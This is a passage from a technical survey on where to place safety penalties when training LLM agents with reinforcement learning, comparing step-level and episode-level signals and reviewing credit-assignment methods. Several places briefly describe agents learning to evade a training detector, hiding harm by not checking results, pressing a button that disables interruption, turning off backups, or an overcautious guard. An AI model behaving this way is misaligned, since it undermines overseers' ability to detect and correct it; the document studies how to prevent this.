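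We can measure how much the label reveals about a single call by how much a violation in that call raises the probability of an "unsafe" label. If the call breaks a rule, that probability is 1. If it doesn't, the label is "unsafe" only when at least one of the other 19 calls breaks a rule. The difference is the probability that the other 19 calls are all safe, which is $(1-p)^{19}$ for a violation rate of $p$.

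| Violations per call | Safe episodes | Difference one violation makes to the chance of an "unsafe" label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 83 points |
| 5% | 36% | 38 points |
| 10% | 12% | 14 points |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0002 points |

At a violation rate of 1% per step, a thousand episodes would contain about ten with a violation at any particular step. All ten would be unsafe, compared with about 17% of the rest, so the learner would have little trouble identifying the step responsible. Longer episodes make this harder, but not dramatically, since 53% of 64-call episodes would still be safe at the same rate.

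The exponential bound therefore matters when almost every episode contains a violation. This could happen early in training, in tasks designed to tempt the agent, or under a long list of strict rules. Real violations are also not independent of each other. A model that misunderstands a rule may break it in every episode, and then the labels give no way to tell that violation apart from anything else the model always does.

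Experiments with simulated robots suggest that episode labels can be informative enough in practice. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole trajectories to learn how much each moment contributed to a violation, without knowing the cost of any action or the safety limit. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on most tasks. But that limit allowed a total cost of 25, so an episode with a single mistake could still be labeled safe, which an any-violation label would not allow.

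### Signals that fade with distance

Unlike in the cases so far, the position of the violation within the episode matters when the label depends only on the final state, because later steps can repair or hide what an early step did. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) analyzes this problem for AI reasoning together with factory production lines, where testing only finished products makes it similarly hard to find a faulty stage.

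The analysis compares two possibilities, that step $t$ was good or that it was bad. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the resulting situations are immediately after the step. (The measure is the chi-squared divergence, which indicates how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart.) If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference, the final outcome retains at most

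$$\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2$$

and the learner needs at least about $1/(\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2)$ outcomes to tell the two possibilities apart.

For example, suppose an agent's workspace is either intact or damaged, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state. In this case, Emadi gives η as $(1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$. After 20 steps, 1.5% of the original difference remains, so judging the early step takes about 68 times as many episodes as judging the last one.

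Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which $n$ outcomes can still reveal whether a step was good:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million episodes and $\Delta^2$ = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 but only 32 if η is 0.7. More data extends it very little. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of episodes adds fewer than seven steps.

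If η is 1, nothing fades, however many steps follow. For example, a file deleted without a backup is still missing at the end, and a final check that looks for it will detect the loss. An any-violation label from a judge that reads the whole transcript doesn't fade with distance either, though other violations can mask a given one. The formula applies best to damage that later steps can partly undo or cover up, and to judges that inspect only the final state. Emadi tested the decay on synthetic chains with known values of η, and the results matched the formula, but they don't show what η is for a tool-using agent.

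Emadi uses coverage to explain why this analysis differs from the result that totals are nearly as good as step labels. In deep processes, coverage gets exponentially worse with length. A more basic difference is that in Jia and colleagues' setting, every step adds its own reward to the total that serves as the label, so a violation at step 3 still counts at step 50, whereas in Emadi's, an early step affects the label only through its effects on later steps.

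Sampling more rollouts from the same starting point also has limits. If the outcomes of $W$ rollouts have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 and 500 are worth 5. On grade-school math problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, which limits any number of rollouts to the value of about two. This is a weaker objection to GRPO than it appears. The correlation reflects the fact that some tasks are harder than others, so it limits what extra rollouts of one task can show about tasks in general. Within a single task, GRPO samples its rollouts independently, and each new one improves the comparison between them.

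### What labels at intervals recover

A designer can also check the agent's work every few steps, an option between one label per episode and one per call. In Emadi's analysis, each check restarts the signal's decay, so the signal at a step depends on how far away the next check is. If every step loses signal at the same rate, even spacing is best because it makes the longest gap between checks as short as possible.

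One of Emadi's examples is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, η = 0.85 and $\Delta^2$ = 0.2. With only a final test, judging the first stage takes at least about 17,000 wafers. Adding a check at the midpoint reduces this to about 290, and four evenly spaced checks reduce it to about 25. If some steps lose signal faster than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps. An agent might lose signal faster when it cleans up temporary files or rewrites its own logs.

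Checks at intervals also solve the combination lock, provided that each check covers only the calls since the last one. A check after every five calls splits the lock into four smaller ones with 32 combinations each. Random recordings would include a safe stretch for each smaller lock after about 67 episodes on average, instead of a million.

What each check measures is crucial. If each one shows whether the agent has broken any rule since the start of the episode, the last check is no more informative than a single label on the whole episode. The recordings would still need to contain a perfect run for the learner to identify the last five safe choices.

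### From recorded data to live training

These results all assume recordings from an agent that doesn't change, whereas GRPO collects new rollouts after each update. This greatly reduces the number of episodes needed in the lock with cumulative checks, because an agent that learns the first five safe choices can repeat them while it searches for the next five. Even if it guesses at random within each group of five, it needs about 128 episodes on average to find all 20 safe choices.

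Without intermediate checks, live training doesn't help with the lock, since each failed attempt still eliminates only one combination. Less extreme cases get easier as the model improves. If violations fall from 20% to 5% of calls, the share of safe 20-call episodes rises from about 1% to 36%, and each label becomes far more informative. The first few safe rollouts are therefore the hardest to get, which is another reason to start with demonstrations.

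The favorable results do not automatically apply to GRPO, because Jia and colleagues' guarantee is for a learner that fits step rewards to all the recorded totals. Plain GRPO does not estimate step rewards, so it keeps the noise from sharing credit across steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than missing information. If they are right, a developer could close much of the gap by estimating step rewards better from episode labels, which is the aim of methods for tracing delayed harm.

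The choice between counting violations and requiring an episode with no violations also affects live training. If each of 100 steps is correct 95% of the time, the training signal for improving any one step is 0.6% as strong under the all-or-nothing objective as under a count, because the other 99 steps are rarely all correct. Emadi proposes starting with the count and shifting gradually toward the all-or-nothing objective as the model improves. Both objectives ultimately favor the same behavior if the agent can comply at every step. Otherwise they may favor different behavior, because only the all-or-nothing objective favors concentrating the violations in fewer episodes.

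## What have experiments found when the two are set side by side?

In theory, step-level and trajectory-level penalties of the same size discourage a violation equally on average, but they differ in noise and in their effect on the calls leading up to it. Few experiments show how much these differences matter for a real agent.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks under three conditions: no safety penalty, a penalty on the offending calls, and a penalty on the whole episode. The same detector would flag violations in every run, so that neither penalty benefited from better detection. Each condition would get the same amount of compute and be repeated with several random seeds, since results can vary widely from run to run, as they did in *RLVP*. A separate detector, or people, would then count the trained agents' violations,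 in case the models had learned to evade the detector used in training.

It makes more sense to match the two versions on λ than on total penalty, because λ determines how much a shortcut must raise the success rate before training favors it. Suppose a ten-call rollout has one violation and λ = 0.5. Before centering, the step-level penalty subtracts 0.5 from one call, while the trajectory-level penalty subtracts 0.5 from each of the ten, or 5 in all. Raising the step-level λ to 5 would equalize the totals, but the step-level version would then discourage the violation ten times as strongly. One value of λ may still suit one version better, so the test should try several and compare violations at equal task success.

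*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) isolated the effect of a penalty on exploration by training two agents from the same model with identical settings except for the penalty, which was zero for one and a fortieth of the success reward for the other. A safety experiment could use the same simple design, but it would need a third agent with the same penalty applied to the whole episode.

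Searches found no 2026 study that applies the same safety penalty at the step level and at the trajectory level while keeping everything else fixed. *RLVP* mainly compared step-level penalties with no penalty, while *Learning When to Act or Refuse* and the checklist method RUBAS compared different trajectory-level rewards. Several other experiments meet some of the conditions for a controlled comparison.

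### Adding a score for each search query

The most relevant safety experiment that updates a model's weights comes from Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*. They trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary questions, the reward was for a correct answer. On harmful requests, leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, it was

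$$r = \lambda_s\left(r_{\text{final}} + \lambda_q \sum_{t} \eta^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{final}}$ is −1.5 if a judge model rates the final answer unsafe, and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. Each search query $q_t$, up to a limit of three, scores $v$ = +1 if the judge rates it safe and −3.5 if not. The factor η = 0.9 gives later queries slightly less weight. The whole safety reward has a weight $\lambda_s$ of 0.5, and the query scores have a further weight $\lambda_q$ of 0.01. An unsafe first query therefore lowers the reward by about a seventieth as much as giving an unsafe answer instead of the least helpful safe one.

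The algorithm was PPO, in which a token's advantage depends on the rewards that come after it. A query's score therefore affects the query and the text before it, but not the text after it. This way of assigning credit resembles the scheme in *DeepSeekMath* more than a strict step-level penalty.

Zhan and colleagues tested the agents on three sets of harmful requests: 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), 313 from StrongREJECT, and 500 from WildTeaming, which disguises them with tricks such as role-play. The version of *SafeSearch* published in 2026 reports that the method reduced harmful outputs by over 70% compared with an agent trained only to answer correctly. The preprint reports a reduction of over 90% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both figures combine the effects of the final-answer reward and the query scores.

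The preprint's ablation separates the step-level and trajectory-level penalties. Each cell gives the 7-billion-parameter model's percentages for RRB, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, in that order.

| Training reward | Harmful outputs | Requests on which the agent searched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 72.8 / 68.6 / 62.5 |
| Full safety reward | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 21.8 / 4.9 / 8.5 |
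| Without query scores | 8.9 / 5.8 / 3.6 | 41.9 / 27.9 / 31.5 |
| Without helpfulness scores | 2.6 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 31.9 / 19.9 / 12.5 |
| Without either | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 15.3 / 1.4 / 1.9 |

The final-answer reward alone achieved between 78% and 98% of the reduction in harm, depending on the test set. Adding the query scores removed much of the remaining harm, for example cutting it from 8.9% to 2.2% on RRB. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. In a separate test that varied the weight on the query scores, every positive weight gave less harm on average than a weight of zero, so the benefit is unlikely to depend on one particular setting.

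But the benefit depended on the rest of the reward. When every safe answer received the same score regardless of helpfulness, adding the query scores made little difference on RRB and slightly increased harm on the other two sets.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the query scores teach the model to search safely, but the last column of the table suggests that the scores instead change how often it searches. When the reward included helpfulness, adding query scores cut searching on harmful requests by about half or more, and harm fell. When the reward left out helpfulness, the agent refused most requests outright without query scores. Adding them made it search more, because safe queries earned a bonus, and harm rose on two of the three sets. Unsafe queries may also not be the main route to harmful answers, since blocking them in the agent trained only for correct answers reduced harm on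 RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%.

The ablation holds the model, tasks and judge constant but not the total reward, because only one version has query scores. It shows that a small step-level signal can improve on a final-answer reward, but not that the improvement came from placing the signal at individual steps. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so the agents may have partly learned to satisfy that judge.

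One more training run would have tested whether the timing of the reward matters, by adding up the same query scores and awarding the total at the end of the episode. If PPO doesn't discount future rewards, each query would still get credit for its own score and those of later queries. The only change is that everything the model writes after a query, including later queries, would also get credit for that query's score. But that score would already be fixed, so PPO's reward-predicting network could learn to subtract it. Any large gap between the two runs would therefore probably come from noise or imperfect predictions.

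### Warnings for each step or each episode

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) came closer to varying only the level of the signal. Its method, EPO-Safe, runs for three rounds. In each round, an agent attempts a small gridworld puzzle three times, then reads a record of its attempts and any safety warnings. It writes up to ten rules to guide its attempts in the next round. The agent never sees the hidden safety score that triggers the warnings.

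In one version, each warning names the step that caused it, while in the other the agent learns only about the episode as a whole. Gallego reports results for three of the five puzzles, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. By the last round, the agent was behaving safely, with no warnings, in all three puzzles under both versions.

In Side Effects, where pushing a box into a corner is irreversible, the agent became safe in the second round with either step or episode warnings. In Off Switch, the agent should not press a button that disables an interruption mechanism. It learned to avoid the button in the second round with step warnings and in the third with episode warnings.

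In Boat Race, the agent with step warnings was safe throughout, while the agent with episode warnings started driving the wrong way in the second round, triggered 45 warnings, and recovered in the third. Gallego attributes the wrong-way driving to the coarser feedback, but chance seems at least as likely. The model's default route in this puzzle is already safe, so the first round presumably triggered no warnings, and both versions would have received the same feedback before the second round.

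The episode-level signal also carried more information than the one bit the paper describes. The paper's prompt template gives the number of warnings in the episode, and a count can be far easier to learn from than a yes-or-no label.

The main limitation is that the model's weights never change. The agent learns by reading a transcript and forming a hypothesis, using its prior knowledge of boxes, buttons and hazards. If an episode triggers a warning and the only unusual thing the agent did was press a button, the agent can guess that the button was the cause. After one round in Off Switch, its rules listed the button's cell as "a dangerous hazard." GRPO makes no such inference and needs many rollouts to isolate the cause.

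The puzzles also make it easy to guess which step was at fault, since they are short and each contains one main hazard. When an agent makes 64 calls in a software project, many more steps could be at fault. So the result suggests that a capable model can often identify the faulty step from an episode-level warning, but it gives little indication of how many rollouts reinforcement learning would need.

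False alarms might widen the gap. When Gallego added false warnings to half of all safe steps, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, though by 59% in the worst puzzle. The agent could filter out the noise by checking whether the same action drew a warning in several episodes. This would be nearly impossible with a single yes-or-no warning per episode, because at that error rate an entirely safe eight-step episode would have a 99.6% chance of triggering a warning.

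### Graded and all-or-nothing scores

Two more papers compare "sparse" with "dense" signals. In both, the terms describe how finely the reward distinguishes degrees of failure, not whether penalties apply to individual steps or whole trajectories.

In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to check scientific claims against figures and tables, using tools that read charts or enlarge part of an image. Their dense penalty subtracts 0.30 for the first tool call that fails to run and 0.15 for each one after that. For malformed calls it subtracts 0.20 and then 0.10, and it subtracts another 0.40 if a rollout contains errors and never reaches a valid answer. This has the shape suggested earlier for safety violations. The penalties have a weight of 0.1 in the reward, so one failed call reduces the reward by 0.03 and three reduce it by 0.06, compared with a reward of 1 for a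 correct answer.

The sparse version gave coarser feedback about the same kinds of error. The model, data, reward weights and training settings were identical, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons available. The dense penalty produced smoother training curves, including those for reward and update size. But Zhou and colleagues do not report whether it improved the finished model's accuracy or reduced its failed calls. Both versions also add the penalty to a single reward shared by every token in the rollout. Failed chart-reading calls are also a nuisance rather than a safety violation.

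Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did study safety in *SafeMCP*, but they trained a guard model instead of the agent. The guard runs on the server that provides the agent's tools. It predicts what the agent's next call will lead to and withholds tools that could then cause irreversible harm. The dense reward depended on how many unsafe tools the guard missed and how many safe ones it withheld. The sparse reward was all-or-nothing, so a guard that caught four of five unsafe tools scored no higher than one that caught none.

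With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the sparse reward lowered the score on harmless requests in the AgentHarm benchmark from 0.69 to 0.59 and left the score on harmful requests at 0.19. Wang and colleagues argue that the sparse reward gave the guard too little to learn from and made it overcautious. Their results on a second benchmark, ToolEmu, are consistent with the first claim but not the second. The sparse reward lowered usefulness there from 0.15 to 0.08 and safety from 0.98 to 0.91, whereas an overcautious guard should have been at least as safe. The guard trained on the sparse reward may instead have been worse at identifying dangerous tools.

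This supports giving partial credit when a judgment has several parts. It is not evidence about where to place a penalty within an episode, because the reward scores a single list of tools.

### Moving the signal in ordinary tasks

Outside safety, a few experiments change which steps receive the credit or blame. In *RLVP*'s file tasks, merging step scores into one reward per rollout slowed learning. The closest case to moving a single penalty is a variant that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *My FAULT*. Their agent reviews each finished episode and lists its own mistakes, citing the step and an exact quotation for each. A program checks the quotations, and the method estimates how serious each type of mistake is from how often it accompanies failure. It then divides a limited penalty among the cited steps.

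On the household tasks in ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% for an earlier variant that applied a trajectory-level penalty to every step. Zhu and colleagues warn that these runs are not matched controls, so the step-level penalty may not explain the whole gap. The earlier variant also used a different penalty scale and a different way of combining scores, and one of its cost estimates failed to update. Such details can matter a lot, since another variant that kept the penalty on the cited steps but held its strength constant, instead of letting it rise and then fade, succeeded only 79.1% of the time.

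Even the full method often penalized the wrong step most heavily. The step with the largest penalty was exactly the one an independent judge considered decisive in 82 of 300 failed episodes (27%).

The method's advantage also shrank on shorter tasks. Starting from the same checkpoint as GiGPO, which derives step-level credit from task outcomes, it scored 10.4 points higher on ALFWorld (up to 30 steps) and 5.0 points higher on an online-shopping task (up to 15 steps), but 2.7 points lower on question answering (up to four steps). This would be expected if sharing blame across an episode matters more in longer episodes, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

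*ZeroVLN* (2026), which trains agents to navigate, compared an advantage for each round of decisions with a single advantage for the whole trajectory, using matched rewards. Agents trained with round-level advantages passed through the goal more often, but those trained with trajectory-level advantages completed more tasks and took more efficient paths. The paper attributes this to round-level credit, which can reinforce reaching the goal even if the agent then wanders off and fails.

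This result may not carry over to safety penalties. It makes sense for credit for reaching a goal to depend on what happens next, because later mistakes can waste the benefit. But a deletion without a backup remains harmful however well the rest of the episode goes. The *ZeroVLN* result applies better to violations that the agent can repair.

Some developers already penalize individual steps. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.05 on exactly the tokens of a step whose tool call caused an error. The training system in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) can lower the advantages of flagged tokens or exclude them from training. These examples show that penalizing steps is practical in large training runs, but they do not show whether it makes agents safer than a trajectory-level penalty would.

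| Study | What it varied | What it found | Main gap as a test of safety penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Query scores added to a final-answer reward | Less harm with the full reward, but no clear benefit without helpfulness scores | Total reward not matched |
| Gallego | Warnings per step or per episode | Same final behavior, sometimes later with episode warnings | No weight updates; small puzzles |
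| Zhou and colleagues | Graded or coarse penalty for tool errors | Smoother training with the graded penalty | Both penalties cover the whole rollout; not about safety |
| Wang and colleagues | Graded or all-or-nothing reward for a guard | All-or-nothing reward lowered the benign score from 0.69 to 0.59 | Trains a guard; does not vary placement |
| Zhu and colleagues | Penalty on cited steps or on every step | 91.0% against 77.6% task success | Other settings differed; not about safety |
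| *ZeroVLN* | Advantage per round or per trajectory | More completed tasks with trajectory-level advantages | Navigation, with no safety penalty |

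## Which step should be blamed when the harm appears much later?

When an agent deletes a directory without checking it, a rule can flag the call immediately. Other calls look routine at first but cause harm much later, so the designer has to trace the harm back to its cause.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's customer records into a new table layout. At call 2 of 12, the agent turns off automatic backups to make the job run faster. At call 9 it runs a migration, a script that rewrites the tables, and a fault in the script overwrites some records. At call 10 it restarts the application that uses the database. At call 11 it counts the records and finds that some are missing, and at call 12 it tells the user. No rule covers backups, so the designer can penalize only the lost data. Let that penalty be λ = 1.

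### Three simple rules

| Rule | Call 2: backups off | Call 9: migration | Call 10: restart | Call 11: finds the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize the call where the harm appears | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalize every call equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount backward by 0.95 per call | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

Penalizing the call where the harm appears is the worst of these, because call 11 only revealed the loss. An agent that never counts the records would finish without a penalty, so training would teach it not to count them. A program that compared the tables after every call would detect the loss at call 9, but the agent would still receive no penalty for call 2.

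Penalizing every call equally amounts to a trajectory-level penalty. The penalty applies to call 2, but within a single update, counting the records gets the same penalty as turning off the backups.

Discounting is the usual way to pass a reward back to earlier steps. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, give the standard formula for the return at step $t$, where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and γ is the discount factor:

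$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

With γ = 0.95, a call's share of the penalty depends only on its distance from the loss. The restart at call 10 therefore gets a larger penalty than either call that caused the damage, and a harmless call 3 would get slightly more than call 2. Huo and colleagues also criticize discounting for not distinguishing steps by what they contributed. They reweight each step according to the environment's reply, raising the weight after a message that indicates progress and lowering it after "Nothing happens". That would not help here, because the commands to turn off backups and to restart the application would both return success messages.

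Discounting weakens the penalty mildly over 12 calls, but a call 40 steps before the loss receives only $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, of the penalty. This matters most when a shortcut earns reward before it does harm. If the reward and the penalty both arrive at the end, discounting shrinks them equally. But suppose turning off backups earns the agent credit for a subtask two calls later and causes the loss 40 calls later. Discounting then leaves 90% of the credit but 13% of the penalty, so λ would have to be about seven times the credit to cancel it.

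### Blame as the change in predicted harm

A better measure of blame is how much each call raised the chance of losing data. Developers who can save and restore the environment can estimate that chance directly. They restore the database, the files and the agent's text to some point in the episode, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it loses data.

| Starting point | Replays that end in data loss | Change |
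|---|---|---|
| Before call 2 | 2% | |
| After call 2 | 20% | +18 points |
| After call 8 | 20% | 0 |
| After call 9 | 90% | +70 points |
| After call 10 | 100% | +10 points |
| After call 12 | 100% | 0 |

Turning off the backups gets 18 points of blame, and the migration gets 70. In a tenth of the replays that start after call 9, the agent notices the fault and undoes the migration. It can no longer do so once the application restarts and begins writing to the new tables, so call 10 gets the last 10 points. Call 11, which counts the records, gets none.

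Writing $H_t$ for the predicted chance of harm after call $t$, the blame for call $t$ is $H_t - H_{t-1}$. When these changes are added up, every intermediate value cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{12}(H_t - H_{t-1}) = H_{12} - H_0 = 1 - 0.02 = 0.98$$

The missing 2 points are the risk that existed before the agent did anything.

The method also assigns blame when no harm occurs. If the agent turns off the backups and then runs a correct migration, the risk goes from 2% to 20% and then to zero. Call 2 still gets 18 points of blame, and the migration gets 20 points of credit. A penalty applied only after data is lost would miss four out of five of these risky choices.

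On average, a trajectory-level penalty gives call 2 the same advantage as accurate replays would. When the agent turns off the backups at call 2, 20% of rollouts lose data. Measured against the 2% baseline, the call's advantage is −0.98 in rollouts that lose data and +0.02 in the rest, which averages −0.18. Accurate replays would give −0.18 every time. With the trajectory-level penalty, the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.4, so it takes about 20 such rollouts for the average to be two standard errors from zero. For a call that raised the risk from 2% to 3%, it would take more than a thousand.

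### What replaying costs

Replays need a lot of computation to reach this precision. Replaying a 12-call rollout once from the start of each call takes 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 calls. With 100 replays per starting point, the total is 7,800 calls, and the estimate for call 2 still has a standard error of about 4 points. The number of calls grows with the square of the episode's length, so a 64-call episode would take 208,000.

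Replaying only from just before and just after calls 2 and 9 would cut the 7,800 calls to 2,800, but the developer would first have to suspect those two calls. Replays may be more useful for occasional investigations than in every update. Once a developer has learned from replays that turning off backups is dangerous, a program can flag that command in all later rollouts with almost no extra computation.

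The percentages also depend on the agent's current behavior. If it learns to test its migrations, fewer replays that start after call 2 will end in loss, so turning off the backups will get less blame. Zhang's survey of credit assignment recommends that researchers state which alternative action and which later behavior a credit estimate assumes, because changing either one changes the quantity being estimated.

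### Matching repeated states

Several methods estimate step credit from the rollouts that training already produces. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which Çağatan and Zhao later tried on gridworlds. Rollouts of one task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page. After the rollouts finish, GiGPO collects all the actions taken from each shared state. It scores each action by the discounted reward that followed, subtracts the average score for that state, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

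For example, in WebShop, a simulated online store, one rollout clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and succeeds. Another rollout clicks "Next Page" from the same results and fails. GiGPO ranks clicking the right item highest, the wrong item second because its reward came later, and "Next Page" last. Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO outperformed GRPO by more than 12 points on ALFWorld's household tasks and by more than 9 on WebShop.

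In the backup case, GiGPO could compare turning off backups with the alternatives at call 2 if several rollouts reached that point in the same state. By call 9 the rollouts have probably diverged, and GiGPO can't compare actions in a state that occurs only once. Matching states by what the agent currently sees can also cause errors. The screen before the migration may look the same whether backups are on or off, and GiGPO would then pool two situations with very different risks.

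### Hindsight credit

Hindsight methods start from the outcome and ask how much more probable it makes an earlier action. Bayes' rule turns this into a ratio of risks:

$$\frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{loss})}{P(\text{action})} = \frac{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{loss})}$$

For call 2 the ratio is 20% / 2% = 10, so if the agent turns off backups in 5% of all rollouts, it does so in half of the rollouts that lose data.

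*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model estimate such ratios itself. The method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took, relative to the average for that rollout. It multiplies this ratio by the discounted reward and adds the normalized result to the GRPO advantage. On ALFWorld, HCAPO raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model to 91.4%, from 77.6% with GRPO.

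HCAPO is better suited to assigning credit for success than blame for harm. A failed rollout has a reward of 0, so the product of the hindsight score and the reward is 0 at every step, whatever the agent did. A safety version would have to show the model the harm, such as the lost data, and multiply the score by a penalty instead. HCAPO also discards negative hindsight scores in successful rollouts, so it would not take credit away from an unsafe call in one of them.

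*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra pass through the model. If an action always has the same effect in a given state, the hindsight ratio for success equals the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. GraphHCA merges all the rollouts of a task into one graph, with a node for each distinct state and an arrow for each action. It gives goal states a value of 1 and failures a value of 0. It gives every other state a slightly discounted average of the values of the states that followed it, and repeats this calculation until the values settle. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of the value. GraphHCA outperformed GRPO by up to 24.6 points on ALFWorld.

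The graph provides some of the information that replays would, without the need to run them. Suppose one rollout turned off the backups and lost no data, while others lost data from the same state. GraphHCA would base the value of that state on all of these rollouts, so the first rollout's decision to turn off the backups would get less credit.

But the logarithm is a problem for harm, because which call looks worse can depend on whether it is applied to the chance of losing the data or the chance of keeping it. Call 2 looks worse by the chance of loss, scoring ln(10) = 2.3 against ln(4.5) = 1.5 for call 9. Call 9 looks worse by the chance of keeping the data, which falls from 98% to 80% and then to 10%, giving scores of −0.2 for call 2 and −2.1 for call 9. Plain differences are the same size either way, at 18 percentage points for call 2 and 70 for call 9.

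GraphHCA also divides each step's credit by the standard deviation among actions from the same state. This division can inflate tiny differences in risk, just as it inflates small penalties in GRPO. For a safety penalty, using the differences without this division seems better.

### A critic for each segment

CARL, Kumar and colleagues' method for tool use, comes closest to treating blame as a change in predicted harm. Its critic, the network that predicts the final result, makes a new prediction at each natural boundary in the episode. The model writes a tool call in one segment, extracts what matters from the output in the next, and gives its answer in a last segment, so an episode with $K$ tool calls has $2K + 1$ segments. If the model searches well but reads the results carelessly, CARL can credit the search and blame the reading. On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could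 answer unaided, the version trained with CARL used tools 53% less than a version trained with PPO and was 9.8 points more accurate.

For the backup case, the critic would predict the probability of data loss instead of a correct answer, and its estimates should go from 2% to 20% to 90%. But CARL trains the critic to minimize squared error, and when harm is rare, learning these estimates reduces that error only slightly. If 2% of rollouts lose data, a critic that always predicts 2% has an average squared error of 0.0196. If 5% of rollouts turn off backups, a critic that accounted for the exact effect would still have an error of 0.0179 after call 2. A developer would probably have to oversample harmful rollouts and then correct the predictions for the oversampling.

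The critic's calibration mattered even for wrong answers, which are much more common than harmful outcomes. When Kumar and colleagues skipped the critic's preliminary training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on one search benchmark.

### Mixing step and episode credit

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the advantages from GRPO and GiGPO in proportions that vary from step to step. The method, GACA, measures how surprising each response was, meaning how little probability the model had given to its own words, and divides by the average for the rollout. With $c_t$ as this ratio, the default weights are

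$$w_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1), \qquad A_t = (1 - w_t)\,A_t^{\text{episode}} + w_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}$$

A response of average surprise therefore gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and one twice as surprising gets all of it.

| Credit used on ALFWorld, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Success |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.05% |
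| GACA's weights, shuffled among steps | 88.54% |
| GACA | 96.88% |

The gain over shuffled weights suggests that it matters which steps get the finer credit. But GACA's score comes from one trained model, at the checkpoint with the best validation result.

How surprising a call is may be a poor guide to whether it causes harm. An agent that turns off backups out of habit gives that call a high probability, so GACA would rely more on the episode's shared credit for the very call that needs attention.

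None of the papers that introduced these five methods tested them on harm. They measured success or accuracy on household tasks, shopping, box-pushing puzzles, factual questions and arithmetic. The closest thing to a safety penalty is GACA's deduction of 0.1 for an invalid action. Çağatan and Zhao measured a hidden safety score after training with GiGPO, but their reward ignored harm. The published gains therefore show that finer credit assignment helps agents learn from a delayed reward for success, which typically arrives in a sizable share of rollouts. A loss that occurs in 2% of rollouts gives the same estimators far fewer examples.

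### Can a model find the decisive step?

A designer could instead give a judge model the finished transcript and ask which step caused the harm. Most tests of this ability concern task failures. The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, averaging 22 steps. *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models at the time were generally less than 10% accurate. Its own 8-billion-parameter tracer beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18 points.

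Newer models do better on short logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 of the Who&When runs, whose median length was 2,400 tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.373 on the benchmark's own scale.

Longer episodes remain hard. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, with human labels for the step that introduced the decisive error. That step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. All the methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge:

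| | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| New method, which compares suspect steps with the instructions behind them | 24.1% | 37.4% |

On Who&When, the existing methods found the exact step 30.4% to 36.4% of the time with the same model. The two sets differ in their tasks as well as their length, so length may not explain the whole gap. But Raj and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 did worse on longer logs within each of three benchmarks, partly because judges settled on a plausible answer early. On 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens, prompting Opus 4.8 to keep looking for evidence it had not yet read raised its score from 0.471 to 0.608. On the short Who&When logs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, the same prompts lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437.

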